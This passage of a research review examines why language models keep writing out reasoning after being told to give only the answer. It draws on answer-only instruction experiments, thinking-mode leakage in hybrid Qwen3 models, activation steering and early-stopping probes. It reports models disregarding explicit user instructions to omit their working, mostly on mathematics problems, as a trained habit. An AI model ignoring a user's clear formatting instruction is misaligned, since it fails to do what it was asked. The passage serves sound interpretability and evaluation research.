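Rewriting a question as yes/no limits the model to two answers and also gives it a specific number to check. Lei and colleagues think the second change is important because the model can verify the number, while an open-ended question requires it to produce the value itself. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. A yes/no question that doesn't propose an exact value, such as "Is the area greater than 40?", would help.

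The researchers ruled out some superficial explanations. Shuffling the options in MMLU changed the share of bare answers by less than 1 percentage point for either local model. With no instruction, replacing the letters A to D with numbers lowered the share by 8 points for Qwen3-4B and raised it by about 5 for Qwen3-32B. Neither change made a noticeable difference under the strict instruction.

### Three responses to a closed think block

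Most of the evidence so far concerns models with a thinking switch. Some reasoning models have none, so people who want a quick answer from them have to improvise. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to get quick answers from one such model, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen developers.

The researchers prompted QwQ-32B to give its final answer immediately after the phrase "The final answer is". They also started its response with a closed think block containing the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking". They then read the responses and sorted them by hand into three types.

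| Type | What QwQ-32B wrote | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | The answer straight away | 948 (71.9%) | 118 (23.6%) |
| Explicit thinking | New reasoning, a second closing marker, then the answer | 296 (22.4%) | 379 (75.8%) |
| Implicit thinking | New reasoning and then the answer, with no second marker | 75 (5.7%) | 3 (0.6%) |

A response of the first type might be only "The final answer is 540." In an example of implicit thinking, the problem describes a man who plants 2 flowers a day for 15 days, of which 5 don't grow. QwQ-32B multiplied 2 by 15, wrote "But wait", subtracted 5 and gave 25. The words "explicit" and "implicit" refer only to whether the model wrote a marker to end its new reasoning. Both types of thinking are ordinary visible text, so the judge in Lei and colleagues' study would presumably label both as explicit reasoning.

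When QwQ-32B explicitly started thinking again, its responses averaged 3,505 tokens on GSM8K and 9,296 on MATH500, compared with about 30 for its no-thinking responses.

Overall, QwQ-32B reasoned on 28% of the GSM8K problems and 76% of the MATH500 problems. Qwen3-32B showed a similar gap between GSM8K and MATH under the strict instruction. Both models reasoned more often on the harder set of problems, even though both sets have the same open-ended answer space.

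QwQ-32B was less clearly disobeying an instruction. Read literally, the prompt specifies where the final answer should go, and a page of working followed by "The final answer is 25" satisfies it. The closed think block implies that the thinking is over, but it isn't an explicit instruction to leave out reasoning. These rates measure something between unrequested reasoning and reasoning against an instruction, so they can't be compared directly with the 62%.

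Zhu and colleagues also picked QwQ-32B partly because it behaves inconsistently when told to skip its thinking. They cite earlier work in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained on written examples of reasoning rather than by reinforcement learning, consistently followed the same kind of prompt. The three types usefully describe what can happen, but their frequencies in one deliberately chosen model don't indicate how common they are in others.

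### Newer models, code, other languages and conversations

Researchers can't repeat this experiment on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, because users can't turn off the models' thinking. Lei and colleagues included no Claude model among the six they tested. They also warn that providers can change the commercial models behind an interface, so even the rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash may change.

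Lei and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to code, other languages, tool use and conversations with several turns. In code, reasoning is hard to define as well as to measure. If a user asks for only a function, a comment explaining why a loop stops early could count as reasoning or as part of the answer. Conversations raise another problem, because a user might ask for bare answers once at the start, and the model might comply for three questions and then begin to explain itself.

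The nearest measurement outside English question answering comes from *Inverse IFEval* (2026), which uses 1,012 questions in Chinese and English to test whether models can follow instructions that conflict with patterns they learned in training. One of its eight categories asks for code without comments. A model that adds comments anyway has ignored an instruction similar to "give only the answer", but many comments only describe what a line does, so the failure rate in that category wouldn't show how often models reason spontaneously.

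## Why do models keep reasoning after being told not to?

Models may keep reasoning because the problem needs written steps, because training has made writing steps a habit, or because they are bad at following this kind of instruction. The evidence favours habit, and a general weakness at following instructions explains little. The need for steps helps explain how the habit forms, because training rewards correct answers and written steps often lead to them.

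The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Where reasoning should persist | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs written steps | On problems too long for one forward pass, in every model | Shorter problems or a more capable network |
| Training made reasoning a habit | Wherever training rewarded or demonstrated steps, even if they don't help | Different training, with the problems unchanged |
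| The model follows such instructions poorly | On every type of question, to a similar degree | Better instruction-following in general |

### Problems that need several steps

The overall pattern fits the explanation that models need written steps, since a forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Lei and colleagues found that models kept reasoning despite the answer-only instruction mostly on open-ended mathematics problems. They suggest that producing a value takes more intermediate computation than checking one. Obeying the instruction also lowered accuracy on these problems, by an average of about 15 percentage points across the five models whose thinking the researchers could turn off completely.

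Even when told to "Think step by step", models with thinking off still wrote explicit inference least often on yes/no questions and most often on open-ended problems, on average.

Models can usually be right on questions that need steps. With thinking off and no instruction about reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 91.3% of MMLU's science, technology and mathematics questions correctly and gave bare answers to 36.4% of them. In the humanities, it scored 71.6% and gave bare answers to 95.5%. Many humanities questions probably depend on recalling a fact, and writing steps is little help if the model hasn't learned it. The high score in science may depend on the steps the model wrote.

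But a difficult problem can't force a model to write steps, because the model can always give a number, right or wrong. GPT-5.4 gave bare answers to nearly all the open-ended problems when the prompt asked for them. Qwen3-235B-A22B reasoned against the instruction slightly more often than Qwen3-4B, even though a more capable model should need written steps less.

Models also write steps that they can easily leave out. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually reasoned on humanities questions when the prompt didn't forbid it, but almost never when the prompt asked for only the answer. Across the models, accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed only modestly with and without that instruction.

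### Are the models just bad at following instructions?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied on humanities questions, which is also evidence against the idea that models follow this kind of instruction poorly. The same instruction stopped Qwen3-4B from reasoning on those questions but made almost no difference on open-ended mathematics. If Qwen3-4B were generally unable to follow the instruction, it would have kept reasoning on both.

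A narrower version of this explanation is more plausible. Models might follow most instructions well but struggle with those that conflict with their training. *Inverse IFEval* tests models on such instructions, including requests for text with deliberate flaws. The paper attributes the difficulty to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and calls the result "cognitive inertia". The categories of instructions it describes involve habits other than reasoning, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

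If this version is right, the third explanation is largely the same as the second, because the model disobeys when its habit is stronger than the instruction. A habit can override an instruction to reason as well as an instruction not to. GPT-5.4 often kept to its usual terse answers when told to think step by step, and the Qwen models mostly kept showing their working on mathematics, as they usually do, when told to stop.

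Giving each model several equally simple instructions, some of which conflict with its habits, would help explain why it keeps reasoning. A model that reliably answers in capital letters but still writes out its algebra when told not to has a specific problem with leaving out reasoning.

### Starting a chain of thought without asking for one

If reasoning is a habit, it should be easy to trigger. Wang and Zhou provided early evidence of this when they found that less probable tokens can lead pretrained models into a chain of thought.

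He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, produced a similar effect by changing a model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method had four steps:

1. They gave each model 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt for a chain of thought.
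2. They compared the features at the first generation step and picked out those that differed most between the two prompts.
3. They increased these features one at a time and kept those that consistently had a positive effect.
4. On new questions, they used the direct prompt and increased the chosen feature at the first step only, leaving the rest of the response alone.

With the direct prompt, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K problems in 17 tokens on average and got 24.5% right. Increasing one feature at the first step raised the average length to 83 tokens and accuracy to 73.3%. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt reached 79.3% but used 234 tokens. The much larger LLaMA-3.3-70B-Instruct improved from 46.7% to 88.8%, and its responses grew from 12 tokens to 53.

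The intervention could also trigger reasoning that didn't help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lengthened Gemma-3-4B-Instruct's responses from 3 tokens to 353, while accuracy fell from 30.8% to 21.7%.

It is less clear whether such a feature represents reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct in which steering three supposed reasoning features either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Steering one of them reduced the AIME score from 26.7% to 10%. The paper also warns that simple changes in wording can raise benchmark scores, so a higher score doesn't show that a feature encodes reasoning. The feature that He and colleagues increased may only make the model more likely to begin a worked solution. That could still help explain why models reason after being told not to,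 because a worked solution tends to continue once it has begun.

These experiments suggest that models can always easily write a chain of thought, and that the first token strongly influences whether they do. They don't show that models start reasoning spontaneously, since the direct prompt produced short answers until the researchers intervened.

### How hybrid models learn two modes

In hybrid models, reasoning can carry over from one mode into the other because training for both modes adjusts the same weights. Developers fine-tune a single model on some examples with long reasoning and others with a shorter response, and a marker in the prompt indicates which kind to produce. Wang and colleagues describe how Qwen3's developers first trained the model to reason, then added the shorter-response mode in a stage they called "Thinking Mode Fusion".

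Once a model is trained, only a few tokens in the prompt separate its thinking and non-thinking modes. In their 2026 study of thinking leakage, Zhu and colleagues traced how Qwen3 uses the empty think block that the template adds when thinking is off. Qwen3 reads earlier tokens through units called attention heads. About 90% of these heads gave the empty block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven in each model gave it 10% or more.

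The researchers then stopped the response tokens from attending to the block and measured how far the activations moved towards the thinking mode, on a scale where 0 is thinking off and 1 is thinking on. Doing this in every attention head moved Qwen3-8B to 1.11. Doing it in only the 5% of heads that attended most to the block moved it to 0.78, compared with 0.03 for a random 5%. The measurements used text the model had already written, so they don't show how its responses would have changed, but they suggest that the off mode depends on a small share of heads continuing to attend to the block's four tokens.

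Switching modes also has its strongest effect on the first token of the response. The researchers compared the two modes' next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was between 17 and 20 at the first token and averaged only 0.02 to 0.03 at each later token, though small differences can add up over a long response.

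### Changing the training changes the amount of reasoning

If the habit explanation is right, different training should change how much a model reasons about the same problems. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 80,000 examples each. They used only long reasoning for one copy, only the shorter responses for another, and a mixture of the two for the third. The table shows their results on MATH500, with marker words counted over all responses.

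| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average tokens | Marker words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses only | Thinking off | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |
| Mixture | Thinking off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Long reasoning only | Thinking on | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |

With thinking off, the model trained on the mixture wrote about seven times as much as the one trained only on shorter responses. Both started from the same model and answered the same problems, so the problems' need for steps can't explain the difference. The difference was much smaller on AIME 2024, where the models averaged 854 and 583 tokens and the model trained on the mixture wrote one marker word in total.

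The model trained only on shorter responses still averaged 430 tokens, far more than a bare answer needs, so its training examples were probably worked solutions. If other developers use similar examples, training for the off mode teaches a model to reason briefly and directly, and the model has had little training in either mode for users who ask for only the answer.

Qwen3-8B, which its developers released as a finished hybrid model, also wrote long responses with thinking off. It averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 11,395 with thinking on. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, averaged 1,729. Some of Qwen3-8B's reasoning with thinking off may have been a response to instructions in the prompt, as in the paper's geometry example.

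Wang and colleagues identified four training choices that shorten responses in the off mode:

- **More data.** They trained on between 20,000 and 140,000 examples. With the largest set, responses to MATH500 averaged 776 tokens, close to a baseline of 609.
- **Different questions for each mode.** Responses were shorter when the long and short examples answered different questions. With 40,000 examples, this changed accuracy by only about 1 percentage point in either mode.
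- **A larger share of short examples.** A moderate increase shortened the off mode's responses and had little effect on the thinking mode.
- **Training in two phases.** Teaching reasoning first and adding the mixture afterwards worked better than mixing everything from the start. With 20,000 examples, it reduced the average on AIME 2024 from 5,654 tokens to 1,847.

Combining these choices reduced the average output on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the number of marker words from 5,917 to 522. The researchers suggest that long examples dominate training when a model sees both kinds at once, because they produce larger adjustments to the weights. They call this the interference hypothesis and say they haven't tested it directly.

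### A separate pathway for each mode

If the two modes interfere because they share weights, giving them separate weights should help. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's activations separately. *Path-Lock Expert* replaces the feed-forward network in every layer with two copies, one for each mode. The last control token in the input determines which copy the model uses for the whole response.

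Each training example adjusts its own mode's copy, along with the attention heads and other shared parts, but leaves the other mode's copy unchanged. The model does no more computation per token than before, since only one copy runs at a time. It needs more memory, but about a third less than two complete models would.

The researchers compared this design with Wang and colleagues' two-phase training, using the same data and the same starting models. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 with thinking off:

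| Design | Accuracy | Average tokens | Marker words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared feed-forward networks | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Separate feed-forward networks | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

Accuracy with thinking on was about 60% in both designs. With thinking off, the model with separate networks was more accurate and wrote less than half as much, so the need for steps can't explain all of the other model's longer responses.

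Separate networks did less well on a difficult subset of GPQA, where they lengthened a Qwen2.5-7B model's responses from 2,910 tokens to 3,857, although the marker words disappeared. Response lengths also vary between experiments. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 5,022 tokens for the released Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 with thinking off, while *Path-Lock Expert*, which has the same lead authors, reports 12,506.

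Even the successful version doesn't give bare answers, probably because of its training examples. The researchers generated the off-mode examples with Qwen3-235B in its own off mode, discarding responses that were wrong, too long or contained marker words. In Lei and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B nearly always showed its working on open-ended mathematics problems when it wasn't told not to, so the new model was almost certainly learning from worked solutions. Separate pathways can make a mode more consistent, but its output still depends on the training examples.

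### Steering a model towards and away from its thinking mode

Developers often train a hybrid model further with thinking off to improve its quick answers. Accuracy may rise because the model learns something new, or because it carries over more of what it already does with thinking on. Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to measure the second effect by intervening inside the network.

Both studies tested the thinking switch on competition mathematics, not a written instruction to give only the answer. They help explain why reasoning appears when thinking is off, but they don't measure whether models disobey such an instruction.

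Liu and Honavar studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B on 120 competition problems, with 16 responses to each. Their leakage direction, v, comes from layer 20 of each original model:

v = average activations with thinking on − average activations with thinking off

They then used this direction in two experiments. In the first, they added a multiple of v to the original model's activations at every token while thinking was off, without changing its weights. If leakage can raise accuracy, this should produce a gain without any training. In the second, they took models trained further with thinking off and measured how far that training had moved their activations along v. They subtracted that same amount during generation to see how much of the accuracy gain disappeared.

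The results for Qwen3-8B show both effects. The trained version in the table is the best one produced by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking off | 17.8% | 4,268 |
| Original, thinking off, with 2v added | 45.1% | 14,587 |
| Trained, thinking off | 47.2% | 9,293 |
| Trained, thinking off, with the movement along v removed | 34.9% | 6,991 |
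| Original, thinking on | 55.7% | 17,782 |

Adding 2v produced nearly the same accuracy as training. Across the three models, the best steered version achieved 92% to 110% of the gain from the best training run.

The second experiment gives the leakage ratio, which is the share of a gain that disappears when the researchers remove the movement along v. For the trained model in the table, it is:

(47.2 − 34.9) / (47.2 − 17.8) = 42%

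This is the lowest of the nine ratios they report. The highest, 79%, comes from a version of Qwen3-8B trained by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. Self-distillation had raised its accuracy from 17.8% to 33.1%, and removing the movement along v lowered it to 21.0%. The ratios were near 50% for reinforcement learning and near 60% for supervised fine-tuning. The supervised fine-tuning result is less surprising because the researchers had trained those models on written reasoning.

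Subtracting something from a network's activations might lower accuracy just by damaging the network, so Liu and Honavar checked for this. Removing the movement along a random direction had almost no effect. Two of the trained models had moved away from the thinking mode and lost accuracy, and reversing that movement raised their accuracy slightly. The intervention made responses more repetitive, but about nine-tenths of the accuracy loss remained when they counted only responses that ended normally.

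The range of 42% to 79% comes from nine of the fifteen trained models. The other six were four that had gained almost nothing and the two that had moved away from the thinking mode. This selection doesn't appear to hide any counterexamples, since every model with a substantial gain had moved towards the thinking mode. But the ratio describes only the effect of further training, not how much of the reasoning in the original model's off mode came from its thinking mode.

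### How rewarding correct answers produces more reasoning

Zhu and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning with thinking off. For each training question, the model generated five responses, and a program scored each final answer as right or wrong. Training made the better-scoring responses more likely. The reward did not depend on how much the model wrote.

The models still began to write more. On 90 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Marker words increased from 1.3 to 13 per response. The original model's accuracy with thinking on was 0.74.

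To test whether the gain depended on the thinking mode, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that separates the two modes. They had the original model read the same text after a thinking-on prompt and after a thinking-off prompt, and recorded how its activations differed. In each layer, eight dimensions out of thousands captured the average difference and the largest remaining variation. As the trained model generated a response, they replaced only its values in those eight dimensions with the original model's values for the same text.

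In a fresh set of responses for this experiment, the original model scored 0.189 and the trained model 0.411. Replacing the eight dimensions lowered the trained model's score to 0.244, which removed 75% of the gain, and shortened its responses from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. Putting the trained model's values for these dimensions into the original model raised its score to 0.300, which reproduced half of the gain.

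Replacing eight dimensions chosen for their large variation removed only 22% of the gain, and replacing eight random dimensions removed none. These percentages come from a small sample, however. With two responses to each of 90 problems, the gain was 40 correct answers, and the main intervention removed 30 of them, or 75%. A difference of four answers would change that figure by 10 percentage points.

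Replacing only the average difference between the modes, a single dimension, removed 22% of the gain. Liu and Honavar found a larger effect from a single direction, but they calculated it from the different text that each mode writes. Zhu and colleagues had kept the text the same and changed only the prompt. When they also calculated a direction from each mode's own text and added it to the original Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 0.19 to 0.60.

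The researchers found more signs of the thinking mode when they exaggerated the effect of training. When they tripled the change that training had made to its weights, Qwen3-8B wrote the marker that closes a think block in 51% of its responses, even though the prompt had already closed the block. In all the exaggerated versions that wrote the marker, it typically came 91% of the way through the response, almost exactly where it comes with thinking on. Accuracy peaked at 0.72, below the thinking mode's 0.74.

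Zhu and colleagues also offer a possible reason why rewarding correct answers has this effect. The training method compares each response with the others in its group of five:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a response that is the only correct one in a group of five gets an advantage of 1.79. If four of the five are correct, each gets 0.45. Training therefore reinforces a correct answer to a hard question about four times as strongly as one to an easy question. The correct responses to hard questions also tended to look more like thinking-mode output. Within each group, correct responses resembled that output slightly more than wrong ones did.

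The differences were small, but training repeats the adjustment many times. A single training step with these advantages moved the model slightly towards its thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the advantages among the responses in each group, the step moved it slightly the other way.

Written steps help models solve hard problems, so training that rewards correct answers also strengthens the tendency to write them. That tendency remains in the weights when a user asks for only the answer. This would explain why Qwen models readily stop reasoning on humanities questions but not on mathematics questions.

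The remaining gap in the evidence is the effect of the answer-only instruction. An experiment could run Qwen3-32B on the same problems with and without the instruction and record the model's position along the leakage direction. This would show whether the instruction moves the model away from its thinking mode. If the visible steps disappeared but the position stayed the same, the instruction would be changing what the model writes without undoing the shift that training produced.

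## Does the unrequested reasoning make answers more accurate?

Unrequested reasoning usually makes answers to mathematics problems more accurate, often by a wide margin. It makes little difference on many other questions, including most of the yes/no and humanities questions that researchers have tested.

Responses that contain reasoning may be right more often than bare answers even if the reasoning isn't the cause, because a model might write steps mainly on questions it would have answered correctly anyway. Or it might write them mainly on hard questions, in which case reasoned responses could be right less often than bare answers even if the steps helped. To find out whether reasoning improves accuracy, researchers have to change how much a model writes while keeping the questions the same.

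### What the answer-only instruction costs

Lei and colleagues ran the same questions with and without the strict answer-only instruction. With the instruction, average accuracy on open-ended problems fell by about 15 percentage points, while the average share of bare answers rose from near zero to roughly 40%.

None of the five models behaved like their average. For each one, the table shows the share of bare answers under the instruction and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with thinking off and no instruction.

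| Model | GSM8K, bare answers | GSM8K, change in accuracy | MATH, bare answers | MATH, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |

The models that gave only the answer, as instructed, lost accuracy, while the two that wrote out their reasoning anyway lost almost none. All the models received the same one-sentence instruction, so its wording alone probably does little harm. The loss seems to come from leaving out the written steps.

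Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern within one model, and its results are some of the best evidence that reasoning despite an instruction not to protects accuracy. It obeyed the instruction on nearly all the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. On the harder competition problems in MATH, it mostly kept reasoning, and its accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 66.1%. As a result, it did better on MATH than on GSM8K with the instruction.

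GPT-5.4 is the easiest case to interpret because it switched from written responses to bare answers on nearly every problem. Its losses of 23 and 29 points are therefore close to the effect of removing all its visible text.

The 15-point average depends on the weighting of the two benchmarks. For the two models they ran on their own hardware, the researchers averaged the GSM8K and MATH scores equally, although MATH has almost four times as many problems. If every problem counted equally, Qwen3-32B's loss would be about 15 points instead of 28, and the five-model average would be about 12.

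In one MATH problem, the answer depended on the word "smallest". Qwen3-4B reached the correct answer, −9, after 61 words of working, but when told to give only the answer, it responded briefly with 9. The researchers suggest that leaving out the working removed the step that would have checked the "smallest" condition.

The softer instruction, which permits a short lead-in, led to lower accuracy than the strict one in five of six comparisons across the three Qwen models and two mathematics benchmarks. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MATH to 36.9% and Qwen3-4B's from 69.1% to 57.9%, while the strict instruction left Qwen3-4B's almost unchanged. The softer instruction may have been easier to follow because it gave the models something to write before the answer.

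Gemini-3-Flash, which the average leaves out, gained 11 points of accuracy on GSM8K, 13 on MATH and 22 on MMLU-Pro under the strict instruction. Formatting might explain some of this. Over the five main conditions, 13% of its responses had no boxed answer that the researchers' program could read, compared with less than 1% for each of the other three models they used through providers' interfaces. If the instruction led Gemini-3-Flash to box its answers more often, its score could have risen even if its answers were no better.

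### Direct, default and step-by-step responses

Comparing all three kinds of prompt helps explain why the instruction lowers accuracy on some benchmarks but not on others. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy with thinking off, with the share of bare answers in brackets.

| Benchmark | Told to give only the answer | No instruction about reasoning | "Think step by step." |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.7% (100%) | 89.4% (100%) | 89.1% (38.3%) |
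| StrategyQA | 72.1% (100%) | 71.3% (100%) | 75.7% (6.0%) |
| MMLU | 80.6% (99.5%) | 82.7% (79.2%) | 84.1% (1.2%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.8% (99.0%) | 69.1% (38.0%) | 68.6% (0.5%) |
| GSM8K | 44.4% (93.2%) | 93.4% (0%) | 94.2% (0%) |
| MATH | 66.1% (26.8%) | 72.3% (0%) | 72.5% (0%) |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, asking for steps raised accuracy by less than 1 point, because the model already wrote them by default. The first column shows how much the default responses depended on those steps. Comparing only the last two columns would understate how much reasoning helps with mathematics.

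On yes/no questions, average accuracy across the models stayed near 85% with and without the answer-only instruction. For Qwen3-32B, this comparison doesn't test whether reasoning helps, because the model already gave a bare answer to every BoolQ and StrategyQA question without the instruction. When the prompt asked for steps, its accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 4 points, and with thinking on it reached 81.5%, 10 points above the default. The other two Qwen models also did better on StrategyQA when they reasoned. On BoolQ, reasoning made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy, except for a small gain by Qwen3-4B with thinking on.

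Models can need reasoning even when the question is yes/no. On the yes/no versions of the numerical questions, the strict instruction lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 81.2% to 60.4% and Qwen3-32B's from 78.9% to 69.6%. On the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.9%. The small effect on the ordinary yes/no benchmarks is therefore due in large part to the kind of questions they contain.

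Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes a model makes. The researchers rewrote MMLU questions in the same way, with some proposed answers true and others false. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-4B accepted 52.9% of the true answers, down from 65.5%, and rejected 85.2% of the false ones, up from 81.6%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 73.5% to 69.1%, but it became more likely to answer "no".

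### Why comparing reasoned and bare answers misleads

Without an experiment like this, comparing a model's accuracy on questions where it reasons with its accuracy on questions where it doesn't can mislead, as results on MMLU show. The table gives MMLU accuracy with thinking off and no instruction about reasoning, again with the share of bare answers in brackets.

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | Science, technology and mathematics |
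|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5% (36.8%) | 78.7% (78.2%) | 83.0% (34.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.6% (95.5%) | 88.3% (87.7%) | 91.3% (36.4%) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.1% (40.6%) | 88.3% (41.4%) | 90.6% (6.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5% (1.7%) | 92.3% (2.2%) | 94.4% (0.3%) |

Comparing subjects doesn't show that the extra text made answers more accurate, because the relationship between reasoning and accuracy reverses depending on which subjects are compared. All four models were most accurate in science, technology and mathematics, where they also gave the fewest bare answers. But Qwen3-4B gave far fewer bare answers in the humanities than in the social sciences, and its accuracy in the humanities was 16 points lower.

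The instruction to give only the answer helps separate the effect of the subject from that of the reasoning. In the scientific subjects, it raised Qwen3-32B's share of bare answers from 36.4% to 97.7% and lowered its accuracy from 91.3% to 84.0%. In the humanities, where the model already gave mostly bare answers, accuracy barely changed, from 71.6% to 71.3%. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 20 points to 13 when almost every answer was bare, so visible reasoning seems to account for roughly a third of the original gap.

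Differences in question difficulty can bias the comparison the other way. When prompted to answer quickly, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B reasoned more often on harder mathematics problems. If a model gives bare answers to easy questions and reasons about hard ones, its bare answers may be right more often than its reasoned ones, even if reasoning improves its chances on every question.

Individual subjects show how much the value of reasoning varies. These are Qwen3-4B's results with thinking off.

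| MMLU subject | No instruction: accuracy (bare answers) | Told to give only the answer: accuracy (bare answers) |
|---|---|---|
| College physics | 87.3% (15.7%) | 62.7% (98.0%) |
| Moral scenarios | 55.6% (0%) | 36.5% (100%) |
| Formal logic | 73.0% (0.8%) | 58.7% (100%) |
| Professional law | 46.9% (11.5%) | 46.2% (100%) |
| Philosophy | 71.1% (92.0%) | 70.7% (100%) |
| Logical fallacies | 80.4% (29.4%) | 82.2% (100%) |

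Qwen3-4B usually wrote text before its answers to both moral scenarios and professional law questions. Removing that text lowered accuracy by 19 points on moral scenarios but by less than 1 point on law. The law section has 1,534 questions, enough to reveal a large effect if there were one. So how often a model reasons about a subject is a poor predictor of how much the reasoning helps.

A model can also leave out reasoning that would have helped. On moral scenarios, where Qwen3-32B gave only bare answers by default, it got 58.8% right with thinking off and 73.0% with thinking on.

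### Accuracy when only some answers are bare

A model that only partly obeys an answer-only instruction produces a mixture of reasoned and bare responses. If r is the share that contain reasoning, and every other response is bare, overall accuracy A is:

A = r·a(reasoned) + (1 − r)·a(bare)

Here, a(reasoned) and a(bare) are the accuracies of the two kinds of response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reasons on 60% of questions, gets 90% of those right and has an overall accuracy of 72%. Then:

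0.72 = 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × a(bare)

a(bare) = (0.72 − 0.54) / 0.40 = 0.45

The overall score of 72% would greatly overstate how well this model did on the 40 of 100 questions it answered without visible reasoning, where it got 18 right (45%). But 45% may not be the accuracy it would have if it gave only bare answers, because the model itself determined which questions received them. How it would have done on the other 60 without reasoning is unknown. If it had got 18 of those right, its all-bare accuracy would be 36%, and if it had got 42 right, it would be 60%. The counts alone allow anything from 18% to 78%.

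The range is narrower when nearly all the answers are bare. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B gave bare answers to 93.2% of the GSM8K problems and got 44.4% of all the problems right. The accuracy of its bare answers must therefore have been between 40%, if all its other responses were correct, and 48%, if none were.

On MATH, the same model gave bare answers to only 26.8% of the problems, so the formula requires an assumption about the accuracy of its other responses. If those were right 72.3% of the time, which was the model's accuracy without the instruction, its bare answers were right about 49% of the time. Under the softer instruction, when most of its responses were probably just a lead-in and an answer, it got only 36.9% of all the problems right. One would expect this difference if the model had given bare answers mostly to easier problems.

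### Stopping the reasoning early

Removing reasoning lowers accuracy on some questions, but this doesn't show which part of the text helped. The extra tokens might help whatever they contain, or the model might choose an answer early and justify it in the rest of the response. Three studies from 2026 tested these possibilities by interrupting models as they reasoned. The models in these studies reasoned in a thinking mode or by default, so the results may not apply to reasoning written against an instruction.

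Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two openly released gpt-oss models. They used MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and followed three steps:

1. They let the model write its full reasoning with thinking on.
2. They cut that text after 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens, and added a version with no reasoning at all.
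3. They gave each shortened text back to the model, ended the thinking stage and recorded which answer letter had the highest probability as the next token.

Accuracy rose as the models received more of their own reasoning. They answered 31% to 42% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly with none of it and 49% to 73% with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Across the models and benchmarks, receiving all of the reasoning improved accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points.

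The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length:

- **Random tokens** changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points compared with no reasoning.
- **Reasoning from a different question** changed it by between −18 and +3 points.
- **The original tokens in random order** raised it by between 0 and 11 points.

Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the reasoning and the order of its steps, not from extra length or text that only looked like reasoning. The shuffled text may have helped in some cases because it still contained useful intermediate results, such as a number close to the right option.

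The baseline is slightly artificial because it measures forced answers. With little or no reasoning, the Qwen models often gave considerable probability to tokens other than an answer letter, presumably because they were likely to write something else first. The researchers counted the most probable letter anyway, even on questions where the model was unlikely to give a bare answer on its own.

### Deciding early and explaining later

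Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of their reasoning, closing the think block and asking for an answer. On average across four tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point for only 32% of the questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

The average combines very different tasks, so it may not mean that most reasoning explains a decision the model has already made. This table shows how often Qwen3-4B gave the same answer at every point, from before its first sentence of reasoning to after its last.

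| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% |
| Mathematics problems with numerical answers | 19.4% |

On the mathematics problems, the answer that the models gave before reasoning changed at least once in about four cases out of five, and in nine out of ten for gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting. The paper's title describes tool choice well, but it doesn't fit most of the mathematics problems.

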